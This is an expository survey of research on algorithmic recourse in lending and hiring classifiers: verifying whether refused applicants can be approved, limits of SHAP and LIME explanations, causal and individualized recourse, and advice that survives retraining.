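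Sometimes the classifier's error rate settles the matter before anyone runs it on the reachable profiles. Take a set of past cases with known outcomes, and call the people who repaid the positive examples. Kothari and colleagues prove that a classifier must offer a person recourse if

number of positive examples it wrongly refuses < number of positive examples in the person's reachable set.

Suppose 1,000 past borrowers repaid, and 60 of them have profiles that a certain applicant could reach. A classifier that wrongly refuses 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least ten of those 60, so the applicant can be approved by matching one of those ten profiles. This follows from the pigeonhole principle and holds for every classifier with that number of wrongful refusals.

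In the lender's table, the reachable set of a repeat applicant over 60 contains 15 people who repaid, and the classifier wrongly refuses exactly 15. The condition fails by one person, and the applicant has no recourse. With many features, though, any given applicant could reach the profiles of few past borrowers, so the condition will often fail even for people who do have recourse.

An auditor can list every reachable profile only when the features take discrete values. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) handles continuous features by sampling reachable profiles at random, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. By its formula, if the classifier rejects all 299 profiles in a sample, an auditor can conclude that fewer than 1% of reachable profiles lead to approval, with at most a 5% risk of being wrong. An applicant may still have recourse,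 because they need only one profile that leads to approval, and it could be within that 1%.

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) provides a certificate of recourse for boosted trees. The method goes through the trees one at a time, picks a branch in each that the person can still reach within a fixed limit on effort, and adds the lowest possible score on that branch to a total. A positive total proves that some action within that limit succeeds. A total of zero or less proves nothing, because other branches might have worked, whereas an infeasible integer programme rules out every action. The certificate takes milliseconds per person, which is fast enough to use during training. A lender can therefore ask for a classifier that gives recourse to, say, 70% of the people it refuses, and then test on fresh cases whether that share is likely to hold for new applicants from the same population.

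### Whole regions without recourse

Testing people one by one can miss future applicants. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVer, a method that instead searches for confined regions, which are ranges of profiles in which everyone has a fixed prediction. Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, so a person can read it as a rule such as "male and aged 21 to 25".

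To prove that a box is confined, ReVer has to show that no permitted action takes any profile in it to approval. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by some non-negative number and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, and ReVer uses these multipliers as the proof.

The lender that penalises past defaults is a simple example. Each of the three actionable features is at most 1, so together they add at most 3 points, and a past default takes off 2. Adding these facts gives a score of at most 1, but approval requires at least 3. This one contradiction rules out approval for every past defaulter, including those who have not applied yet. ReVer searches for the box and the multipliers together and returns the largest box for which a proof exists.

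Farkas' lemma applies to continuous quantities, but many features are yes-or-no. Lawless and colleagues prove that treating these features as continuous does not change the answer for the most common types of constraint.

One experiment compared ReVer with the simpler practice of checking existing records. It used home-equity loan data, divided into 155 groups of people with the same immutable features. In 91.6% of the groups, everyone in the training records either had recourse or did not need it. But 37.4% of all the groups passed this check even though they could include an applicant with a fixed prediction. How much this matters depends on whether such people apply. In records held back for testing, they appeared in only 1.9% of the groups, though a lender that uses a classifier for years will see many more people than a test sample contains.

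ReVer works only for linear classifiers, and there can be too many confined boxes for a lender to reasonably list in a refusal letter. Lawless and colleagues found at least 100 in each of the three datasets they studied, although each dataset had fewer than 50 features.

### Why useful scores sometimes have to jump

The results so far concern what a person can achieve, whatever explanation they receive. Two other results concern feature attributions. One natural way to use an attribution is to raise the features with positive scores and lower those with negative scores.

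Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some classifiers, no attribution method can have two properties that people want. The first is recourse sensitivity, which means that whenever a person has a way to get the result they want, their attribution scores point towards one. The second is robustness, which means that a tiny difference between two people never causes a sudden jump in their scores.

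An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a bank looks only at the amount requested. It approves requests of $5,000 or less as small loans and $15,000 or more as business loans, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can adjust their request by up to $6,000. An applicant who asked for $6,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so their score must be negative. The score must be positive for an applicant who asked for $14,000, because they can succeed only by asking for more.

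If the score changes smoothly as the request rises from $6,000 to $14,000, it has to pass through zero, which gives the applicant no direction. Yet every applicant in this range has a direction that works, because requests up to $11,000 can come down far enough and requests from $9,000 can go up far enough. So either some applicant gets an unhelpful zero, or the score jumps and two applicants a dollar apart get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with the curve *x*<sup>2</sup>, where a person at the bottom can climb either way.

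The theorem also applies to counterfactuals, since the difference between the proposed profile and the present one is a list of directions. The nearest counterfactual points in a useful direction whenever a useful change is within reach, so by the theorem it may not be robust.

LIME and SHAP may not show a user how to change an input to get a different decision. One example in the paper comes from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. An artificial classifier rejects photos in which the person does not stand out enough from the background. For one rejected photo, all the attribution methods tested gave every pixel the same score. Following those scores would brighten or darken the whole picture evenly, leaving the contrast between the person and the background unchanged.

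The theorem limits actionable explanations less than the paper's title suggests. It does not apply to linear classifiers, for example, because their nearest counterfactual changes smoothly from person to person. Where the conflict arises, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, because an applicant who asked how to get a loan cares more about an answer that works than about whether a near-identical applicant got the same answer. They also suggest giving a set of options. The applicant in the middle could be told that either a smaller or a larger request would succeed, which fits the proposal by Wachter and colleagues to offer several counterfactuals.

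### The same score, opposite effects

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a harsher result about a narrower class of methods, which includes SHAP but not LIME. These methods are complete, meaning that a person's scores add up to the difference between their prediction and the average prediction for a comparison group. They are also linear, in the sense that if a classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution.

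Completeness makes a feature's score depend on the model's predictions for people very different from the applicant. Suppose a model predicts the chance of repayment from income alone. It gives Alice, who earns $40,000, a 40% chance, and the average prediction for the comparison group is 60%. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires it to account for the whole gap, so its score is −20 percentage points.

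In one such model, the predicted chance rises steadily with income above $40,000. In another, it dips just above $40,000 and recovers only at much higher incomes. Both models can give Alice 40% and the group 60%, so her score is the same in both, but a $5,000 raise would increase her predicted chance under the first and reduce it under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both, provided that models can take moderately complicated shapes, as neural networks can. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and guesses whether raising the feature would help. The user has one worst-case chance of being right among models where it would help, and another among models where it would not. These two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves with ½ and ½. Even if a feature's score is zero, the prediction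 may change sharply when the feature does.

The theorem describes a worst case, and a lender's classifier may be nothing like the constructions used to prove it. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it does not establish how often SHAP misleads people about classifiers in use. But SHAP can also mislead on simple nonlinear models. For the family of curves *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a bell curve, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on the comparison group, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time.

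Their remedy is to change the feature and rerun the model to see the result, many times if necessary. Testing a reachable set does the same, but only for changes the person can make. A letter listing the applicant's highest-scoring features could therefore name only actionable ones and still leave the applicant unsure whether to raise or lower them.

### Assumed and real action sets

Every proof that a particular person has or lacks recourse takes the action set as given. A proof that someone lacks recourse holds as long as the assumed set includes everything they can really do. It still holds if obstacles rule out some of the assumed actions, because none of those actions would work anyway. But a proof that someone has recourse holds only if they can really take at least one of the actions that would work.

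Kothari and colleagues try to use only constraints that apply to everybody, such as physical limits. They recommend using recourse audits to flag harmful classifiers, but never to certify safe ones. This caution is justified because an audit can count people as having recourse even when their only route to approval is to triple their income. For one credit dataset, for example, the constraints that Lawless and colleagues use allow anyone's monthly income to rise from under 3,000 to over 10,000.

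People may also disagree about what belongs in the set. Cheon and colleagues (2025) propose repeating the test with each version of the set. If the prediction barely responds under any version, the disagreement doesn't need to be settled. If it responds under some but not others, the verdict depends on which version describes the person's options correctly. They also suggest removing one constraint at a time to see which one is blocking approval.

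Neither check helps if every version leaves out the same possibility. In the home-equity data, Lawless and colleagues hold an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk fixed. But this estimate, like a credit score, can probably change even though applicants can't change it directly. If paying down debts improves it, some people the audit counts as having no recourse could still get the loan.

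## Causes and personal limits on what a person can change

Sorting features into changeable and unchangeable works poorly for something like the credit-risk estimate in the home-equity data, which applicants can probably influence but cannot set. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that the same problem affects features people can set, such as income. To reach the profile that a counterfactual describes, a person has to intervene, or act on one or more features, and this may change other features too.

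### How a raise becomes savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera trace these effects with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per feature. Each gives the feature's value in terms of the features that affect it and a leftover term, which stands for everything relevant that the data do not record. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000.

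The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so the causal model includes

bank balance = 0.3 × salary + *u*,

where *u* is the leftover term. A counterfactual method that ignores this equation might tell the applicant to reach a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. To predict what a $10,000 raise would really do, we need three steps:

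1. Find *u* from the applicant's present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, 85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

| Action | Salary | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Add $5,000 to the balance | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Get a $10,000 raise | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and $1.50 through savings, so a $10,000 raise is enough, not $25,000.

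The nearest counterfactual is the $30,000 balance, but the raise is the easier action by the paper's measure, which divides each change by the range of that feature in the population. Salaries vary much more than balances, so the raise counts as about half as hard. The ranking depends on the measure, and an applicant who can borrow $5,000 from their family may well find that easier than getting a raise. The extra savings from the raise also take time to build up, so an applicant who reapplied on the day of the raise would have a total of only $210,000.

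The effects of a change can also work against the applicant. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. To put the example in dollars, suppose the gap must be $10,000 and the applicant's is $5,000. A $5,000 raise would be enough if their spending stayed the same. If they spend half of every extra dollar, they need a $10,000 raise, and if they spend all of it, no raise will be enough.

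Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that, in general, making exactly the changes in a counterfactual is sure to produce the profile it describes only if none of the changed features affects any others. They also prove that the easiest intervention never takes more effort than making the counterfactual's changes, because the search over interventions includes those changes.

One example from German credit data is a 32-year-old man who wants to borrow $1,938 over 24 months and whom the classifier rates as a risky borrower. The nearest counterfactual is the same man at 38, so he would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this takes 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, the actions taken from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the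 causal method's for one type of classifier and 65% more for another.

The repayment period in this example is mutable but non-actionable. The method never recommends changing it, but recalculates it when the man changes the size of the loan. A credit score works the same way. "Your credit score is too low" doesn't by itself give Alice anything to do. But if she knows that her score is 600, that her bank would approve her at 640, and that each $1,000 of card debt she repays adds ten points, she can read it as advice to repay $4,000.

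### When nobody knows the causal model

The advice to Alice depends on the accuracy of the figure of ten points per $1,000. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, and they fitted the German equations by simple linear regression. They reply to critics that ignoring causes is no safer, because it means assuming that no feature affects any other.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if the features a person acts on affect others, only someone who knows the true causal equations can, in general, guarantee recourse. Even a randomised experiment, however large, may not reveal these equations. Suppose a trial of debt counselling finds that half of the participants who receive it have good credit scores, and so do half of those who don't. The counselling may do nothing, or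 it may turn every bad score good and every good score bad. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but counselling would help a refused applicant with a bad score only in the second. The proof uses a pair of causal models that are indistinguishable in this way.

The paper offers two methods that aim for a high chance of success instead of a guarantee. One averages over many possible equations and recommends an action only if the expected result clears the approval threshold by a safety margin. The other estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in every feature that the action leaves alone. In a simulated loan dataset with a simple classifier, advice based on a single fitted linear model worked for only 19% of people. The averaging method worked for everyone and required about 14% more effort than the best advice given full knowledge. The subgroup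 method worked for 94% and required about 50% more effort. With two other classifiers, the linear model's advice worked for 80% and 94% of people.

Both methods require at least a causal graph, which shows which features affect others but not by how much. Several graphs often fit the same data. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whose lender cannot tell whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt works under either graph but takes slightly more effort.

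Such a compromise does not always exist. In simulations with 20 features in a chain and 20 possible graphs, Li and colleagues found an action that passed their test under every graph for only 341 of 1,000 people, and that action led to a loan for 251 of them. When they required success under only 80% of the graphs, they found an action for 436 people, but it led to a loan for only 184.

In a simulated loan study from the same paper, the results depended even more on what applicants could act on. The strict method found advice for over 90% of applicants when they could change their savings directly. When they couldn't, it found advice for 20% with four candidate graphs and 1.9% with eight.

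Even a correct model may not predict the result of a second application, because the hidden conditions represented by its leftover terms can change in the meantime. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, goes to office hours and retakes it two weeks later. Her sleep and stress may have changed by then, though her ability probably hasn't. They propose learning how stable these hidden conditions are from records of the same people before and after they act. Few methods go this far. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), for example, assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

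### Changing the prediction or the real outcome

So far, an action has counted as successful if it changes the classifier's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls this acceptance and distinguishes it from improvement, which is a change in whatever the classifier is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a hospital uses a classifier to screen visitors for Covid based on their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may gain acceptance without improvement, because they are let in but are just as likely to be infected. Getting vaccinated counts as improvement because it lowers the risk of infection.

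A causal model of the features alone cannot rule out the cough drops, because they do change the symptoms. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup therefore add the real outcome to the model. Their method looks for the easiest action that gives a good outcome with a chosen probability, *γ*, and that action targets only causes of the outcome.

Improvement also makes acceptance likely if the classifier is accurate enough. Suppose its average score after the action equals *γ*, and it accepts anyone who scores above a threshold *t*. Let *η* be the chance of acceptance. People it accepts score at most 1 and people it refuses score at most *t*, so *γ* ≤ *η* + (1 − *η*)*t*. Rearranging gives

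*η* ≥ (*γ* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

If an action has a 95% chance of leading to a good outcome and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%.

The paper also tests a partly simulated hiring classifier that predicts programming skill from features such as degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Methods that aimed only at acceptance always recommended polishing the applicant's GitHub profile, but almost nobody who followed this advice became qualified. The improvement method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort.

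An applicant who only wants the job might reasonably prefer the easy advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup reply that an employer who promises to honour that advice commits to hiring unqualified people, while one who makes no promise may update the classifier and reject applicants who followed the advice. They accept, however, that fooling a classifier may be justified if its purpose is morally questionable.

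*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the advice causes the classifier to be updated. If many applicants use tools that add fake daily activity to their GitHub profiles, the activity stops indicating skill, and a retrained classifier will learn to ignore it. In an experiment based on college admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed advice aimed at acceptance by nearly 80%. Advice aimed at improvement continued to work in every setting tested.

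In theory, an applicant could follow sound advice, become qualified and still be rejected. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier rejects everyone with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people tend to be less able to work independently, a trait the data do not include. Among the original degree holders, 55% are qualified. If the rejected applicants all get degrees, their skills improve, but only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, an updated classifier rejects everyone with a degree, including those who became qualified by getting one.

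### What people's records show about change

Someone still has to decide which features people can act on. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose checking such decisions against records of the same people at different times. They compare the change a counterfactual requires with the most similar changes in the records and average the differences. They give more weight to features that rarely change, so a counterfactual that changes one of them scores badly.

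One test used hospital records with 1,350 features, taken at admission and four hours later. A standard program suggested how patients could have avoided a prediction of respiratory failure. About half of its suggestions changed something immutable, such as the patient's religion, and 74% had scores so bad that they must have included a change to a feature that never changed in the records. When the program could change only vital signs, every suggestion was plausible, but it found suggestions for only 120 of the 229 patients. However, a feature that stays the same for four hours may well change over a year.

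The second test used the Adult data, with an income above $50,000 as the wanted prediction. A default search changed an immutable feature in 84% of its suggestions. For one 33-year-old Black woman, it suggested changing her race to white, her age to 38 and her family role to husband, while leaving her gender as female. A search guided by time-series data never suggested changing immutable features, but only 53% of its suggestions reversed the prediction, compared with 93% for the default search, and none did for this woman. Asemota and Hooker had to simulate the careers in this test, and their simulation never let immutable features change, so it is unsurprising that the guided search left them alone.

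Time-series data also cannot show whether people changed on purpose, or whether a particular applicant could make the same change. Asemota and Hooker call a change "plausible" if it is possible in general, and "achievable" if the particular person can make it. Going back to college is plausible for most people, but may not be achievable for a single parent with two jobs.

### What one person can manage

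*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (April 2026) builds such personal limits into causal recourse. A hard constraint rules out changing a feature, as when someone cannot raise their income because they care for a relative. A soft constraint gives a possible but difficult change a higher penalty in the search. The paper proposes asking people, before giving them any advice, to mark the features they cannot change and then rank or score the others by difficulty.

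The main experiments use simulated loan applicants and four features that would count as actionable on a universal list: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers picked at random which of these each person could change, then compared two methods. One searches exhaustively using the true causal model and accepts only plausible profiles, meaning those at least as common in the data as the person's present one. The other, iCARMA, is a much faster neural network that favors plausible profiles but doesn't require them.

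| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: advice works | iCARMA: advice works | iCARMA: profile is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| Three | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| Two | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| One | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Personal limits therefore lower the exhaustive search's success rate, while for iCARMA they mostly reduce plausibility. The 22% figure probably understates how many people have a way to get approved, because a rare profile can still be possible. Without the plausibility requirement, the exhaustive search succeeded more often, but its success rate still fell as the limits tightened. On real credit data, iCARMA's success rate fell from 88% to 75% when it had to respect random limits.

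The average cost of the advice rose only slightly as people's options shrank, but this average leaves out everyone for whom the search found no advice that works.

Soft constraints do less damage. When iCARMA ran without people's rankings, 85% of them got advice that included a change they had ranked among the hardest. Using the rankings cut this to between 3% and 4%, and over 99% of the advice still worked, but the share of plausible profiles fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%. The exhaustive search, which was restricted to plausible profiles, still gave at least 39% of people a change they least wanted. That advice is useless to anyone who cannot make the change they ranked last.

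The paper argues that universal lists can make structural limits look like personal failings. If a bank tells a refused applicant to save more, the applicant may be blamed for not doing so even if they have nothing left after rent. The paper quotes Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's concern that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, energy and money to pursue it.

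The loan experiment gives some idea of how much a universal list could mislead. With all four features available, the exhaustive search finds about 96 in 100 people a way to get approved. If each person can change only two, it finds one for about 54, so the universal list would give the other 42 a plausible option that they cannot use. This gap depends on invented limits, and real ones could be looser or tighter. The criticism also applies less to audits like those of Kothari and colleagues, which use universal constraints only to find people who have no recourse at all.

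Using one list of changeable features for everyone can also hide unfairness between groups. Another simulation assigned each applicant a race at random, so race was unrelated to income, savings or any other feature. It then gave 90% of white applicants, but only 5% of the others, a profile that made income and savings more likely to be changeable. These different limits caused gaps between the races in how much effort the advice required and how plausible it was. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would not have detected those gaps.

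Respecting everyone's limits leaves some people with no advice that works. The paper suggests that governments or other third parties could take on part of the burden, for example by helping people who cannot make the changes alone, but warns that people might then exaggerate their limits. Without such help, it argues, people have little reason to lie because they would only get worse advice.

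## Computer experiments on how often explanations help

The simulated applicants in the last section got complete recommendations, but lenders usually send refused applicants only a list of features that counted against them. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon and colleagues audited such lists. They trained classifiers on three public lending datasets, listed up to four features for everyone the classifiers refused, and checked whether changing any one listed feature could lead to approval. They chose four because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends that number of reasons for a refusal letter.

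### The responsiveness score

To find out whether a feature would help, Cheon and colleagues change it in every way the person could and run the classifier on each result. The feature's responsiveness score is the share of these changes that lead to approval:

score of feature *j* = (approved profiles reachable by changing *j*) ÷ (all profiles reachable by changing *j*).

Only *j* changes, apart from automatic side effects. Someone who adds three years to their account history, for example, also gets three years older.

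In the paper's example, a classifier refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. These are the changes to one feature that the applicant could make:

| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Three loans to two | Approve |
| Three loans to one | Deny |
| Three loans to none | Approve |
| No guarantor to one guarantor | Approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans work, so that feature scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor feature works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. A feature is responsive if its score is above zero.

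The score is the chance that a random change to the feature would work, but people don't make changes at random. The classifier would approve this applicant after they paid off one loan but reject them after they paid off a second, which nobody could guess from the words "number of loans". A high score also doesn't mean a change is easy. If nine in ten of the possible income values lead to approval, income scores 0.9 even for someone with no prospect of a raise. Cheon and colleagues describe their scores as upper bounds for this reason.

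A score of zero is more dependable, because it means that no value of the feature works, including values the person would struggle to reach. If every feature scores zero, either the person has a fixed prediction or they need to change two or more features together.

### Three lending datasets

The audit used the following data:

- HELOC: 5,842 applications for home-equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition in 2018.
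- German credit: 1,000 loan applicants, in a dataset from 1994.
- Give Me Some Credit: 120,268 borrowers, from a 2011 competition.

For each dataset, Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier), a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (a program for boosted trees). They turned most amounts into yes-or-no features, such as "monthly income of at least $5,000", so they could list every reachable profile. Their constraints were meant to apply to everyone.

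The logistic regression for HELOC refused 56.1% of people. Of those it refused, 41.0% could get approved by changing one feature and 36.8% only by changing several together. The other 22.2% had no recourse.

A list fails if none of its features is responsive. In the HELOC data, 59.0% of the people refused (36.8% plus 22.2%) have no responsive feature. If a lender sends a list to everyone it refuses, at least that share of the lists will therefore fail, whether they come from SHAP, LIME or any other method. The table gives this minimum failure rate for each of the nine classifiers, calculated from the audit's results, next to the failure rate for SHAP.

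| Data and classifier | No recourse | Joint changes needed | Floor | SHAP lists that fail | After dropping immutable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 36.8% | 59.0% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3% | 37.0% | 68.3% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 53.1% | 21.6% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4% | 18.3% | 25.8% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
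| German, random forest | 28.6% | 23.4% | 52.0% | 89.1% | 64.6% |
| German, XGBoost | 11.8% | 20.0% | 31.8% | 99.1% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 12.0% | 27.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 26.8% | 21.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 12.5% | 24.0% | 43.3% | 30.6% |

(One floor differs by 0.1 from the sum of the two columns before it because of rounding.)

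The choice of classifier greatly affects how many refused applicants have recourse. The three HELOC classifiers are almost equally accurate. Given one good and one bad borrower from the test data, they rank the good one higher 78.5% to 79.0% of the time. But XGBoost leaves 53.1% of the people it refuses without recourse, compared with 22.2% for logistic regression. A lender could switch from XGBoost to logistic regression with little or no loss of accuracy, which would probably help applicants more than any rewording of the refusal letter.

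### How much of the failure comes from immutable features

The last column of the table shows the results for "action-aware" SHAP, which sets the score of every immutable feature to zero and fills the list with the highest-scoring features that remain. This is the obvious remedy if explanations are useless because they list immutable features.

Dropping the immutable features helps little on HELOC. With logistic regression, 77.3% of SHAP lists fail. The floor accounts for 59.0 percentage points, and dropping the immutable features removes another 7.0. In the remaining 11.3 points, the person has a responsive feature, but the list consists entirely of other changeable features.

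LIME does worse to begin with and gains more from the remedy. Its failure rate for the same classifier falls from 92.7% to 76.8%.

On the German data, every SHAP list for logistic regression fails when immutable features are included. Removing them lowers the failure rate to 65.1%, but the lowest possible rate is 25.8%. The 39.3-point gap comes from lists that name changeable features that don't work, even though another feature would have.

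Across the nine classifiers, dropping immutable features eliminates between 2% and 9% of SHAP's failures on HELOC and between 22% and 35% on the other two datasets. For LIME, the range is 11% to 50%. Listing features that people cannot change therefore causes some of the failures, but it is rarely the main cause. On HELOC, most failures occur because no single change would work. On the German data, poor choices among the changeable features matter at least as much for two of the three classifiers.

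This calculation covers immutable features in the *explanation*, but those in the *classifier* cause further problems that editing the list cannot fix. Ustun and colleagues proved that everyone has recourse if every feature can be changed freely and the classifier approves somebody. Every fixed prediction in the table therefore depends on some limit on how features can change, such as a permanent record of late payments.

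The floors also make lists look slightly worse than they are. For the 36.8% of refused HELOC applicants who need joint changes, a list might name exactly the features that have to change together and still count as a failure in the audit. Such a list could be useful if it came with advice to change them together. Only the 22.2% with no recourse can't be helped by any advice about features.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing the features with the highest responsiveness scores instead. They give the example of one person whom XGBoost refused on the Give Me Some Credit data. The SHAP list for this person is history of late payments, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), age and number of dependents. Of these, the person can change only credit utilisation, and no change to it would reverse the refusal. The responsive features are monthly income and having multiple credit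 lines, neither of which is on the SHAP list.

The new lists contain only responsive features by design. Only people who can succeed by changing one feature get a list. On HELOC with logistic regression, they make up 41.0% of those refused, and their lists average 2.3 features. For fixed predictions, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting developers or regulators. People who need to change several features together would get a warning that changing just one won't work. Whether a lender may lawfully leave out its main reasons for a refusal is a separate question.

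### What counts as changeable in the German data

The German results depend heavily on the audit's assumption that 27 of the 36 features are immutable. Eight of those 27 describe the size and length of the loan, yet an applicant can usually ask for a smaller loan. If the audit had allowed this, more people might have had recourse, and some of the SHAP lists that failed might have passed.

*ElliCE* makes the opposite assumption about the same data, allowing the loan itself to change. In one example, the nearest counterfactual that met the method's other requirements changed the applicant's age. With age, gender and foreign-worker status held fixed, and a preference for changing few features, the method recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period. This actionable counterfactual required a larger total change. It is good advice, but it would count as impossible under the audit's constraints.

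In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such constraints on a larger scale. They trained a neural network on five features from the Adult census data and wrote rules for what could change. Age and sex were fixed. Education could move by one level, occupation could change only to a related one, and weekly hours could shift by five or ten. They then looked for ways to reverse the income prediction for 1,000 people.

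An unconstrained random search reversed 77.8% of the predictions, but only 2.7% of its suggestions obeyed the rules. DiCE, a widely used counterfactual program, reversed 74.2%, and 4.2% of its suggestions obeyed the rules. PACE considers only changes that obey the rules. It found a suggestion for only 24.0% of people, but that is far more than the 2% or 3% who got a usable suggestion from either of the other methods.

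This result is due to the rules rather than the search method. In a test on 200 people, a random search restricted to the same rules succeeded exactly as often as PACE.

The rules are also why PACE so often found nothing. With one step allowed, a high-school graduate can reach "some college" but not a bachelor's degree, which is four steps up. When Iakovets and colleagues allowed two steps, the success rate rose from 24.0% to 41.3%, and with six steps it reached 82.7%. Loosening the step limit can therefore more than triple the share of people with an "actionable" explanation, without any change to the people or the classifier. Some of the rules are odd. They let someone with a bachelor's degree go back to an associate degree, and they hold age fixed while people study.

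### The right feature in the wrong direction

Even a responsive feature can mislead people when the list doesn't give the direction or amount of change needed. Cheon and colleagues tested this on a second version of the Give Me Some Credit data, which kept income and credit utilisation as exact amounts. They retrained XGBoost and, for each of the 23,459 people it refused, tried 500 random changes to each changeable feature.

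Monthly income appeared on 48.1% of the SHAP lists. It was responsive in 20.6% of these cases, but in 10.7% the only way to get approved was to earn *less*. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Almost anyone who read "monthly income" on a refusal letter would try to earn more.

Credit utilisation appeared on 32.3% of the lists. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The classifier would approve them if they cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. They would therefore get the loan if they cut utilisation to 66%, but not if they cut it further, to 55%.

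Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME lists included at least one feature that worked in the expected direction and kept working beyond some threshold. No list consisted only of such features.

Part of this may be due to a flaw in the classifier. It ranked 93.7% of pairs of borrowers in the right order on its training data but only 83.0% on new data, which suggests that it had learned accidental patterns. The narrow band of approval around 66% looks like one of them. Cheon and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot have such bands, because increasing a feature always moves the score in the same direction. That direction could still be wrong. For other classifiers, they suggest adding the thresholds to the letter.

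### Whether advice survives a new classifier

All these tests assume that the person reapplies to the same classifier. But lenders retrain their models, and many different models, together called the Rashomon set, can fit the same data almost equally well. A recommendation that works for one of these models may fail for another.

*ElliCE* looks for the nearest profile that all of these models would approve. For a linear classifier, let *θ* be the weights of the best-fitting model, *z* the new profile and *t* the score needed for approval. The method requires

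*θ*·*z* − √(2*ε* *z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z*) ≥ *t*.

The first term is the profile's score under the best model. The square root is a safety margin that grows with *ε*, the amount by which a model may fit worse and still count as near-best. The matrix *H* describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change. If the data provide little information about the right weights for a profile like *z*, near-best models give it different scores and the margin is large. The formula approximates the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid, so the guarantee covers the models inside the ellipsoid but not necessarily every near-best model.

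The paper tested the recommendations on neural networks retrained with different random seeds, which change the random parts of training. A recommendation passed only if it produced an approval in every retrained network.

| Data | *ElliCE* | T:Rex |
|---|---|---|
| FICO lending data | 100% | 83% |
| German credit | 100% | 99% |
| COMPAS reoffending data | 100% | 42% |

T:Rex, an earlier method, was also designed to survive model changes, so these figures don't show how ordinary counterfactuals would do. A third method, which allows for bounded changes to the network's weights, also scored 100% on the FICO data but took 135 times as long as *ElliCE*.

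Small deliberate changes to the weights were a harder test. On the FICO data, almost none of T:Rex's recommendations remained valid after these changes, while all of *ElliCE*'s did. On COMPAS, only 43% of the standard *ElliCE* recommendations remained valid, although a variant with stronger regularisation reached nearly 100%.

Safer advice usually requires more from the person. On the FICO data, *ElliCE*'s recommendations were 13% further from people's current profiles than T:Rex's in the retraining test and 83% further in the weight-change test. The paper proves that, for linear classifiers, this distance grows as the method covers more models. An applicant may reasonably prefer an easier change with an 83% chance of still working if the model changes to a harder one that is nearly certain to work.

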